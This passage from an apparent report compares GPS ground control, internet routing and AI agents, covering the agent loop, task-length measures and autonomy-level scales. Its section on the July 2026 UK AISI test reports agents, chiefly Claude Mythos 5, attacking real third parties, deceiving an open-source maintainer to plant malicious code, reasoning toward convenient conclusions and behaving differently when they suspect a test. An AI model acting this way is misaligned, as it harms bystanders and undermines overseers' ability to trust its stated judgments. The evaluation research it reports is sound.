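Responsibility for the fault is also awkward to divide, because the Air Force broke its own specification by broadcasting an out-of-date reference time but could still have met the government's published performance standard. At the time, that standard required the error in civil time to be no more than 40 nanoseconds for 95% of the time. Engineers usually measure this over 30 days, and 5% of 30 days is 36 hours. A receiver that accepted the bad data could therefore have been wrong by over 300 times the limit for 13.5 hours, and the month would still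 have met the accuracy standard.

A separate commitment covers sudden large errors that come without a timely warning. For that receiver, up to 15 satellites exceeded the limit of 120 nanoseconds. Kovach and colleagues conclude that GPS met both commitments for receivers that respected the validity dates. That is a fair reading of the documents, though people who help to run a service have some reason to prefer such a reading. A telephone company whose alarms went off all night might object that the ground station should have checked the date before sending the data to 15 satellites.

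The paper recommends doing that, by checking each upload after the software prepares it and before it goes to the satellite. It also calls for better monitoring, so that operators don't have to hear about faults from users, and for published advice to receiver makers.

Other people check GPS against its standard over longer periods. The current standard, the *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance Standard* (2020), sets out the performance the US government provides to civilians. Researchers at the University of Texas compared a full year of GPS performance with this standard in ARL:UT's *2020 GPS SPS performance analysis* (2021). They worked under a military contract, but the standard is public, so a sceptic with good receivers could repeat much of the work.

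### The replacement system that never took over

People also control GPS by deciding which software may command the satellites. For most of the past two decades, that software has been the Architecture Evolution Plan, a ground system the Air Force introduced in 2007. In 2010 the Pentagon commissioned Raytheon to build a successor, the Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX), which was due by 2016. The Pentagon cancelled OCX on 17 April 2026, when it was ten years late.

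By January 2026 the OCX programme for GPS ground control had cost about $6.27 billion, according to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing ‘insurmountable’ challenges* (2026) gives an earlier projection of $3.7 billion.

In July 2025, after several years of factory tests, the Space Force formally accepted OCX from Raytheon, with some known problems still to resolve. This gave the government ownership of the software, but OCX did not yet control the GPS constellation. According to DOT&E, OCX would first command four satellites as a trial, then take over the whole constellation, and only after that receive operational acceptance. The trial had already been delayed into fiscal 2026.

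Once government testers connected OCX to real satellites, ground antennas and receivers, they found many more faults than the factory tests had. Thomas Ainsworth, then the acting head of space acquisition, told Congress in March that there were extensive problems across all of OCX's subsystems, many of them unresolved (Ainsworth 2026, *FY27 Space Budget Hearing*). The Pentagon cancelled the programme three weeks later on his recommendation. Colonel Stephen Hobbs, who commands the unit responsible for GPS, said the problems "would put current GPS military and civilian capabilities at risk". Raytheon's parent company, RTX, replied that it had delivered the system in 2025 and had supported the Space Force since.

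Public statements describe the faults only in these general terms, and DOT&E planned to classify its detailed assessment, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous OCX would have been. Safety was not the only consideration. The Vanguard USA's *SDA Tranche 1 launch targets Oct. 10 as GPS moves off OCX* (2026), drawing on Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Erin Carper, a senior acquisition official, explained the decision by the need to have ground control ready on time for the next satellites and to limit the remaining test risk. If OCX had been cheaper and closer to schedule, its developers might have had more time to fix the same faults.

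Still, the Space Force found the faults while the old system was controlling the satellites, and users noticed nothing. AT&T found the flaw in its 1989 update only after every switch was running it. Tests on real equipment can miss a flaw as rare as AT&T's, but a staged handover limits the damage. A fault that appeared during the trial would have affected only four satellites, because the old system was still controlling the other 27.

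Refusing to hand over control also creates expenses and risks. The Space Force now has to extend the old system to command the next model of satellite, GPS IIIF, which it plans to launch from 2028. Since the cancellation, it has awarded Lockheed Martin another $199 million for this work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in October that the decision creates risks for launching, checking and operating new satellites, as The Vanguard USA's *GAO finds Pentagon GPS backup efforts fragmented* (2026) reports. The ground software has to be ready by early 2027 for a 2028 launch.

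The Space Force has also changed how it plans to buy such software. In November 2026 it asked companies about a contract that would combine maintenance of the ground system with regular upgrades. DefenseScoop's *Space Systems Command eyes mid-2028 for GPS sustainment upgrade contract* (2026) reports that the award is planned for mid-2028. Smaller upgrades are easier to test and undo than a complete replacement, though each will still need to be checked against real satellites.

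Monitoring was the weak point in 2016 and is still unfinished. The *GPS Civil Monitoring Performance Specification* (2020) lists what the government should check in civilian signals and says OCX might take on many of those checks. A newer civilian signal, L5, is installed on 21 satellites, but the ground system can't yet monitor it. The Space Force's recent control contracts don't include the upgrade, though the Space Force says it expects to award contracts for that work soon.

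## How AI agents choose actions, and how much they now do alone

Unlike a GPS satellite or an internet router, an AI agent has to work out for itself which actions would achieve its goal. It does this one tool call at a time, in a cycle engineers call the agent loop.

### The agent loop

Suppose that a small company's website goes down at night, and that the company has an agent with the instruction "restore service". The loop would run roughly like this:

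1. Software assembles the context, which is all the text the model has to work from. It includes the instruction, a description of each tool, any rules the company has added and, after the first step, a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model processes the context and proposes a tool call, such as opening the server's error log.
3. A program around the model, which developers call the harness, checks the proposal against the agent's permissions and executes it.
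4. The harness adds the result to the context. The log might show that the disk is full.
5. The model runs again on the longer context. It proposes another tool call, asks a person a question, or reports that the job is finished.

On the second pass the model might propose deleting old files. If the company requires approval for deletions, the harness waits until someone on the night shift answers. After the deletion, the model might call a tool that loads the website, find that the site works, and stop.

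The model only produces text, and the harness carries out every action, so people can apply fixed rules to each proposed action before it runs. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which a classifier, a separate program that screens requests, checked every command and file edit before execution.

A long job can produce more text than the model can take in. The harness then replaces the earlier record with a summary, a step developers call compaction, and the model continues from the summary. If the summary contains an error, the agent keeps working from it.

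### Where an agent's choices come from

The tool call that the model proposes depends on its training, its instructions and everything else in the context. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, first to make it good at predicting text and later at completing tasks. Developers choose the training material and decide what counts as success, but they don't write a rule for what to do when a disk is full. If the agent deletes the wrong files, engineers can't find and correct a faulty instruction in the model the way AT&T's engineers did in their switching software in 1990.

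Instructions narrow an agent's choice of actions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, covers topics such as agents that stop before the work is done, approval rules, and subagents, which are additional agents that take on part of a job. Anthropic arranged the guide by symptom and tells developers to start with the section that matches what they observe. Developers usually have to run an agent to find out how well new instructions work.

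The rest of the context comes from the agent's surroundings, and nobody chooses all of it in advance. An error log, web page or email can change the next step. Models also normally select words with some randomness, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs.

A rule table for an agent would need a row for every text that might appear in its context. Engineers could write rows for the most common faults, such as a full disk or an expired certificate, and this ordinary automation would probably handle those faults better than an agent. Companies use agents largely for cases that nobody has listed.

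### Three routes and 10^39 sequences

The regional internet provider's router, in the earlier example, had three routes to a university and compared them in a fixed order. The agent that has to restore service might have 20 tools and take 30 steps. If it can use any tool at each step, the number of possible sequences is 20 multiplied by itself 30 times:

20^30 = 2^30 × 10^30 ≈ 1.07 × 10^39

A router can also have many possible sequences of choices. If it chooses among three routes 30 times in a row, there are 3^30, or about 200 trillion. But a technician who knows the route announcements and the owner's preferences can work out by hand which sequence will occur. Nobody has a procedure like that for the agent, and this difference matters more than the number of possible sequences.

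The figure of 10^39 is the number of possible sequences of tool calls, not a measure of how dangerous they are. Nearly all of the sequences are useless, such as opening the same log 30 times. But a single call can do serious damage, for example by deleting the only copy of the customers' orders to free up disk space. The count also leaves out the inputs to each call. The command line is one of the 20 tools, but it can run thousands of different commands, so the agent has far more than 10^39 courses of action.

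Limiting an agent with five tools to ten steps instead of 30 cuts the number of possible sequences from about 9 × 10^20 to 9,765,625, which is still too many for anyone to check one by one. Permissions help in a different way. If all five tools can only read data, none of those sequences deletes anything, and the company can be sure of this without predicting what the agent will do.

### How long a task an agent can finish

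The best-known measure of what AI can do unaided comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR rates tasks by how long they take a person, and estimates the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. An estimate of eight hours at 50% would mean the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person eight hours. The model may take much less time than a person, and the estimate doesn't measure how long the model can safely run unattended.

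People supply a lot in such tests, including a clearly stated task and a way to score the result. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this favours tidy problems, because a computer must be able to judge success or failure. Naam also argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in messy research work, but says that METR understands this gap and has been working on its tests.

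OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on real work by the company's own researchers, estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These agents therefore succeed half of the time on tasks of around two to four hours, or a little less. According to Naam, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly in OpenAI's data between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. That is a fair point against the forecasts, but success rates for both task lengths in OpenAI's report still at least doubled from March to October.

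Success depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes and need substantial correction by people.

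The trend is hard to interpret because these success rates cover only jobs that researchers chose to hand over. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Researchers who have learned which jobs suit an agent will see more successes even if the model stays the same. The bias could also go the other way if they give a better model harder jobs.

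### What OpenAI's researchers still do

In mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI did 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every workday by a human researcher, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. By October, according to Infobae, each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. If those workdays are also eight hours long, each researcher was running about 46 hours of agent work a day. Two thirds of the researchers had four or more agents running at once at their busiest times.

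Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes people setting the strategy and the AI executing the work. OpenAI's researchers mostly described the same arrangement. For GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, the researchers responsible for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) said that people came up with all the central ideas and agents helped implement them.

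The division was less clear two months later, for GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said that the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are recollections from a small group at a company that sells the tool, so they are weak evidence about how much the agent contributed. They do suggest that an agent, unlike a telephone exchange, can influence the goal as well as the means of achieving it.

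### A thousand agents and one theorem

The Anthropic experiment that Martin describes is a better test of whether agents can work alone at scale. A team of 1,000 agents, running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check line by line. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. In September 2026, a researcher working with dozens of agents produced the first complete computer-checked version in 11 days. The team of 1,000 took 28.7 hours, with no researcher directing it.

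People had nevertheless prepared a good deal beforehand. They gave the agents:

- 60 statements to prove, which were the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it
- a one-sentence sketch of the classical route to the proof
- the definitions that the statements use, and 47 smaller results that the earlier project had already proved
- a hierarchy of one lead agent and 999 helpers
- a shared database, where the agents claimed tasks, exchanged notes and recorded finished work

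The milestones probably mattered most, since they broke one large problem into 60 smaller ones. The harness also sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time left, with encouragement to keep going. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, without internet access. The classifier screened the team's actions beforehand, and a monitor also reviewed them.

In the earlier project, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the work. When Anthropic's staff ran 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

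The task suited agents unusually well because its specification was exact. It didn't matter which of an astronomical number of routes the agents took to the proof, because a program called Lean checked every step and rejected any faulty proof. An instruction such as "restore service" has no comparably complete check. A test can confirm that the website loads, but it won't detect that customers' orders are gone unless someone wrote it to look for them.

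Most agents also work with tools that can do more harm than a proof checker. The UK AI Security Institute's study of 177,000 agent tools, mentioned earlier, found a shift over time towards tools that take actions. A tool that reads a calendar only gives the agent information, while one that sends invitations or moves money changes something for other people. Users still decide which tools to connect, and the shift doesn't show how often anyone approved the resulting actions. But it makes an agent's bad choices more likely to affect someone outside the conversation.

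### The test incident of July 2026

The same institute (AISI) had an incident of this kind in one of its own tests. AISI is a British government research organisation that examines the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the task, in which an agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and had switched off the safeguards against misuse to measure the models' full ability.

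In some runs, the agents involved real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. In the worst case, an agent running Claude Mythos 5, a restricted-access Anthropic model, tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and used deception to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

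AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, according to ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026). In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. AISI's security team discovered the problem through unusual data transfers and contained it within an hour of discovering it.

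Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) quotes AISI's view that deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task", and reports that AISI was unsure how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional. This matters because attacking a fictional person in a security exercise is harmless and may be what the exercise requires.

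### What the replays measured

AISI tried to settle the question by replaying the incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the task just before the agent submitted the malicious code. This time a simulator without internet access supplied the results of all its tool calls, so nothing it did could reach anyone.

The researchers edited the summary the agent was working from, inserting up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. They then measured whether the agent carried on with the attack, counting preparation as carrying on. Separately, they asked the model whether carrying on would harm a real person.

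With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly ruled out the attack, and the agent continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Most of the other models the researchers tested also showed a gap between answers and actions, although the gap shrank for some when the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real. A company can't reliably find out whether an agent will respect a limit by asking it.

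The researchers also built 100 simulated security challenges to test whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. Each challenge had a stated target, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to anyone else. They also examined the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, to find out why the models had refrained in other runs.

| Model | Runs with an attempt on an unrelated party | Main reason in its written reasoning for holding back |
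|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

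Some of these rates are less reliable than they look. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a correct statement that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real network. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of 200 runs and might have gone further with a higher one. The last column is also a reason for caution about GPT-5.5, since a model that holds back mainly because an attack looks too difficult could well attempt an easier one.

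### Were the tasks to blame?

A sceptic could say these cases show that the tasks were badly set and reveal little about agents. AISI gave a model with strong hacking skills an open internet connection, removed its safeguards and told it to break into something. ETV Bharat reports that faulty prompts in some runs made the task harder and pushed the agent towards more extreme solutions. The list of forbidden targets didn't mention the maintainer. The agent's summary also used words such as "persona" for real people, which suggested they were part of the exercise.

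Anthropic's other incidents seem to fit this reading. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which the company's models broke into real organisations' systems during tests built by a single outside partner. The prompt described a simulation without internet access, which was false because a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, largely from its own testing and training, and found no other case as severe.

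However, only 9.2 million of those transcripts, or 2%, contained enough signs of internet access for a closer review. In most of the rest, the agent probably had no way to reach a real target. The scan therefore shows that serious incidents are rare under Anthropic's usual restrictions, but provides less evidence about how agents behave without them.

The replays test the sceptical reading more directly. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because the task misdescribed the maintainer, correcting the description should have stopped it, but 16 corrections did not. The explicit ban cut attacks from 25 of 25 runs to 3 of 25, so the sceptic is right that instructions matter. But a list of bans, like a rule table, covers only the cases someone foresaw. AISI's staff had not imagined that an agent with a simulated network to break into would target a stranger's software project, just as the company with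 the full disk might not think to forbid deleting the orders.

Different models also behave differently on the same task. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the original transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. All four models had the same badly designed task. That design explains why an agent could reach a real person, but the difference in attack rates must come from the models.

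Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the cause is what they call motivated reasoning, in which a model favours whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. When they asked models whether the maintainer was real, they found 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. About a third of Mythos 5's answers included the argument that the exercise had to be solvable, so its designers must have provided this person as a target. This is circular, because it assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 produced more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company, so a simple lack of ability doesn't explain them.

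The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, though they had no access to the training data and call their evidence indirect. If they are right, better instructions would fix only part of the problem, and the developer would also have to change the training.

Anthropic's newer models rarely or never attempted an attack in the 100 simulated challenges. But they were also much more likely to suspect a test than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't determine how much of the improvement would remain in ordinary work, where the agent has no reason to suspect a test.

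## How levels of autonomy are defined and measured

A level of autonomy is a step on a scale that describes how work is divided between a person and a machine. Engineers often express it as a single number, as in a Level 4 car or a Level 4 network. The scales cover different kinds of work, so Level 4 on one can mean something quite different from Level 4 on another.

### Ten levels for a single decision

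In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale in a study of people who operate undersea vehicles from a distance. It ranks a decision by how much say the person has in it and how much the computer reports back. Suppose the agent that found a full disk could free some space by deleting old files. The levels would run like this:

- Levels 1 to 4: a person decides what to delete, and the computer's help with the decision grows from none to recommending particular files.
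- Level 5: the computer deletes the files if a person approves.
- Level 6: the computer announces the deletion and goes ahead unless a person stops it in time.
- Levels 7 to 9: the computer deletes the files by itself. At 7 it always tells a person afterwards, at 8 only if someone asks, and at 9 only if it judges that the person should know.
- Level 10: the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

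An internet router ranks high on this scale, at level 8, because it switches to another route when a cable breaks and engineers find out only if they check. A coding agent that waits for approval of every command is at level 5. The scale describes the person's part in a decision, not how the machine reached it, so a router that applies a fixed list of tests can rank above an agent that worked out its own plan.

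A single level also can't describe a machine that collects information by itself but leaves the decision to someone else. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore rate four stages separately in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. They meant the model to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. In GPS, for example, monitoring receivers and estimating software handle the first two stages automatically, while staff decide whether to take a faulty satellite out of service.

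### Levels for cars and networks

The best-known scale today is the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale for driving. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise its six levels. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 1 a single automated system assists, and at Level 2 several work together while the driver stays engaged. A Level 3 car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver under its stated conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

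The conditions in which a vehicle can drive itself matter as much as its level of automation. A shuttle that can only follow one loop around a campus could be Level 4, because nobody has to be ready to take over. A car that can handle most motorways but needs an attentive driver is Level 2, even though it can drive in far more places.

Telephone and internet companies use a similar scale for network automation. The *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) from TM Forum, an association of telecommunications companies, divides running a network into five tasks: carrying out actions, noticing what is happening, analysing why, deciding what to do, and setting the goal, which the industry calls "intent". People do all five at Level 0. The system takes over gradually, in roughly that order. At Level 4 it does the first four by itself and shares the goal-setting with people, and at Level 5 it does all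 five.

A company starts by using a questionnaire to score one scenario, such as managing faults in the radio network, rather than giving its whole network a level. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) points out that press releases often omit this. For example, the Level 4 rating that the Australian company NBN Co earned in June covers how it deals with a weather condition that bends radio signals on their way to homes. Most operators are still between Levels 2 and 3 overall.

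3GPP, the standards body for mobile networks, uses the same five tasks. Under its *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, a decision that a person has reviewed overrides the system's own decision at every level, including Level 5. Even a "fully autonomous" network would therefore formally remain under human authority, though the rule only helps if somebody reviews the decision in time.

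### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the 2025 essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, names each level after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Call on the agent for help and approve what it suggests |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan, divide up the tasks, and take over the agent's work at any time |
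| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Supply passwords, resolve problems that block the agent, and sign off consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

Their main claim is that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that this choice is separate from how capable the agent is. To show this, they describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and surroundings, could handle a request for a report on the use of generative AI in the United States at all five levels. At Level 1, the user decides what to look for, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages. At Level 3, the agent drafts a research plan, rewrites it if the user objects to a step, and checks its references with the user. At Level 5, the agent delivers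 a finished report with data analysis, and the user only watches.

If that is right, an agent with more autonomy isn't necessarily better, since even a weak agent can run alone on a simple, well-defined task. Feng and colleagues see a case for Level 5 mainly where the user's involvement would make the result worse, or where the agent can't affect anything outside a closed environment.

The claim clearly holds for permissions that the harness enforces, since a developer can require approval for every deletion whichever model the agent uses. It is weaker where the agent has to judge when to ask. Requiring sign-off for "consequential actions" works only if a person or system can identify them, and Feng and colleagues list this as an open question. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, Mythos 5 carried on with an attack that it had described as harmful when asked, which is a reason not to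 leave that judgement to the model.

Another scale treats this judgement as part of autonomy. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) rates a group of agents on Mirsky's six levels, from 0 to 5. The agents could send email, run commands and manage files on their own, but they reached only Level 2 because they couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand over to a person, as Level 3 requires. On Feng and colleagues' scale, asking for help tends to lower an agent's level even when it comes at the right moment, so an agent that runs commands without asking would probably be at Level 4 or 5.

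Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, accept the split between autonomy and capability but think Feng and colleagues give no procedure for choosing a level. Their own procedure, written for the oil company ExxonMobil, uses two five-level scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what the company allows it to do. Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which sets an upper limit on the allowed level. They then lower that level until the risk is acceptable, considering whether people can undo the agent's actions. People can undo changes an agent saves to a shared code archive, for instance, but not what it does to a chemical process. Advanced coding agents get a 4 for capability, so the company may let them work towards a goal without approving each step, but Zheng and colleagues expect the company to keep most applications at 3 or below.

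That upper limit makes sense for AI agents but would be odd for infrastructure. A router can't plan, so it would get the lowest capability rating, and the company could use it only when a person called on it. Routers have run unattended for decades because their behavior is predictable, and neither scale measures predictability.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues also propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that would let outsiders rely on a developer's choice of level. It would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. Other developers and agents could read it before working with the agent.

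A third party would issue the certificate. The essay suggests a government institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The idea comes from the safety case, in which a developer argues that a system is safe in a particular setting. The issuer would test the agent privately and either grant the certificate or ask for changes. A new tool or setting would invalidate the certificate and require the developer to renew it, though a minor update could go through a quicker review.

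Feng and colleagues expect certificates to help evaluators focus their tests. For an agent certified at Level 4 or 5, evaluators could concentrate on its long-term planning, and for one at Level 2 or 3, on how it decides when to consult the user. Certificates could also help developers combine agents. A team of only Level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of only Level 5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer it.

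A certificate issuer's private tests may not show how an agent behaves in ordinary use, because several recent models often infer that they may be in a test. Users can also raise an agent's level in seconds, for example by switching Claude Code to automatic approval. Its certificate would therefore have to state the most permissive setting, and an outsider would learn little from it about how a particular customer runs the agent.

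Companies can use the levels without the certificates. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) is a method for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves. It adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

### Four systems on the scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy as only one of four properties, each from 0 to 5:

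- Autonomy is how far a system acts without outside direction. They adapted these levels from the ones for cars.
- Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. A system with a small influence on physical objects gets a 3, and so does one with a moderate influence that works only through people.
- Goal complexity runs from pursuing one aim directly (1) to balancing and ordering many subgoals (4) and generating goals of its own (5).
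- Generality runs from a single task (1) to every kind of human mental work (5).

They rated a Waymo driverless taxi and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, an early Anthropic agent that can stand in for a coding agent. They didn't rate routing or GPS, but their definitions are clear enough to apply to them, at least roughly. The other placements in the table are also approximate.

| Scale | Internet routing | GPS | Driverless taxi | Coding agent |
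|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank's levels (1–10) | 8 | 5 or 6 for uploads | 7 or 8 | 5 with approvals, 7 without |
| Stages the machine handles | All four | Gathering and analysis, with people sharing the rest | All four | All four, though actions may wait for approval |
| Driving levels (0–5) | Not applicable | Not applicable | 4 | Not applicable |
| Network levels (0–5) | 2, because its rules are fixed | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
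| User's role | Close to observer | Close to approver | Close to approver | Any of the five, depending on settings |
| Autonomy (0–5) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Efficacy (0–5) | 3 | 2 or 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Goal complexity (0–5) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Generality (0–5) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Routing scores higher than the coding agent on autonomy but lower in the last two rows, so the autonomy score alone could mislead a reader into thinking that routers need closer watching. A router has one goal, which it pursues by applying the same tests to every set of routes, and it can't do anything else. A coding agent breaks a bug report down into subgoals that nobody listed for it, and it can do this for many kinds of program or take on a different task, such as writing a letter. People usually have this difference in mind when they call the telephone network controlled and have doubts about AI agents.

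The taxi is as autonomous as the router, and its goals are as complex as the coding agent's. It has to balance safety, speed and comfort while it plans a route and obeys traffic rules. But it only drives, so its makers know in advance what kinds of situations to test it in.

A router's autonomy score of 4 depends on counting only direction given at the moment of action. At Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's lowest level, a system can act only in the manner dictated by its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. A router's owner has dictated its preferences, so if rules written years ago also count as direction, the score drops to 0. The definition doesn't settle whether decisions at design time count, so two careful reviewers could put the same router near opposite ends of the scale.

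The coding agent's ratings will also be out of date. Today's agents finish much longer tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet could, and one that runs overnight without approvals might well get a 4 for autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that changing a system's tools or surroundings can alter its profile considerably.

### The dispute over levels

The strongest criticism of autonomy levels came from the Pentagon's own advisers. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many studies of levels that the Defense Department had funded, and concluded that they were of little use to designers and even did harm. Levels drew attention to the computer, when the result depends on how the computer and its operator work together. They also gave the false impression that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. A drone may take off by itself and follow a planned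 route while a person interprets its camera images, and control of each function can pass between the person and the computer during the flight.

The board thought this mistake caused practical problems. Engineers who aim for a higher level may neglect the displays and tools that people need to work with the machine, and the armed forces then have to add staff to compensate. Demand for unmanned aircraft had also exceeded what their designers planned for, and the board found it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. It wanted designers to specify who does what in each phase of a mission, at each rank from pilot to commander, and to state the trade-offs of more automation. For example, software that finds the best plan for situations its designers foresaw may handle unexpected ones badly.

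Sheridan agrees with part of this. According to Canellas and Haga (2020), he said in 2018 that his levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation", and he criticised the US road safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as unsuited to their purpose. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists other objections that the engineer David Kaber collected, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome.

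*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an AI model, supports the board's point about tasks. Nine of the main contributors rated AI's part in 11 kinds of work on a scale of 1 to 5. Running experiments and deploying the model reached 4. Designing the model's architecture and its learning algorithms scored 2, with no individual rating above 3. An average over the whole project would have described hardly any of the work accurately. The contributors were rating their own project, so the pattern is probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

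Defenders of levels can accept all this and apply a level to each function. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley presents levels as settings that designers choose for each function and can change while the system runs. TM Forum's scenarios take a similar approach. People still disagree about whether levels help predict how a person and a machine will perform together.

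In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) argue that the degree of automation affects how people perform. This degree rises when a machine does more at each of the four stages or takes over the later ones. They combined 18 experiments that varied it and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced people's workload. When the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and had been less aware of what was going on. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

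The critics Jamieson and Skraaning tested the idea with professional crews in a simulated nuclear plant and found no such trade-off. Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve failed in that experiment while the crew's automated assistant kept working, and a working assistant may well help people deal with a stuck valve. The study also did not measure routine performance, and perhaps had too few crews to detect a difference. These are good objections, but they weaken the evidence against the trade-off without adding any in its favour. Wickens and colleagues concede that their 18 experiments included hardly any professionals in realistic settings, and they call the question open.

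The finding is a plausible warning for anyone who has to take over a long job that an AI agent has got wrong. But it comes from people who supervised one machine doing a known task, and an agent that has spent hours on its own plan may be harder to take over from.

### How to measure autonomy

Most evaluations of autonomy really measure capability, as *Defining AI Agents* points out. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) does this in an orderly way by grouping the steps of a job by complexity and calculating a success rate for each group:

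success rate at complexity k = steps of complexity k that the agent completed ÷ all steps of complexity k

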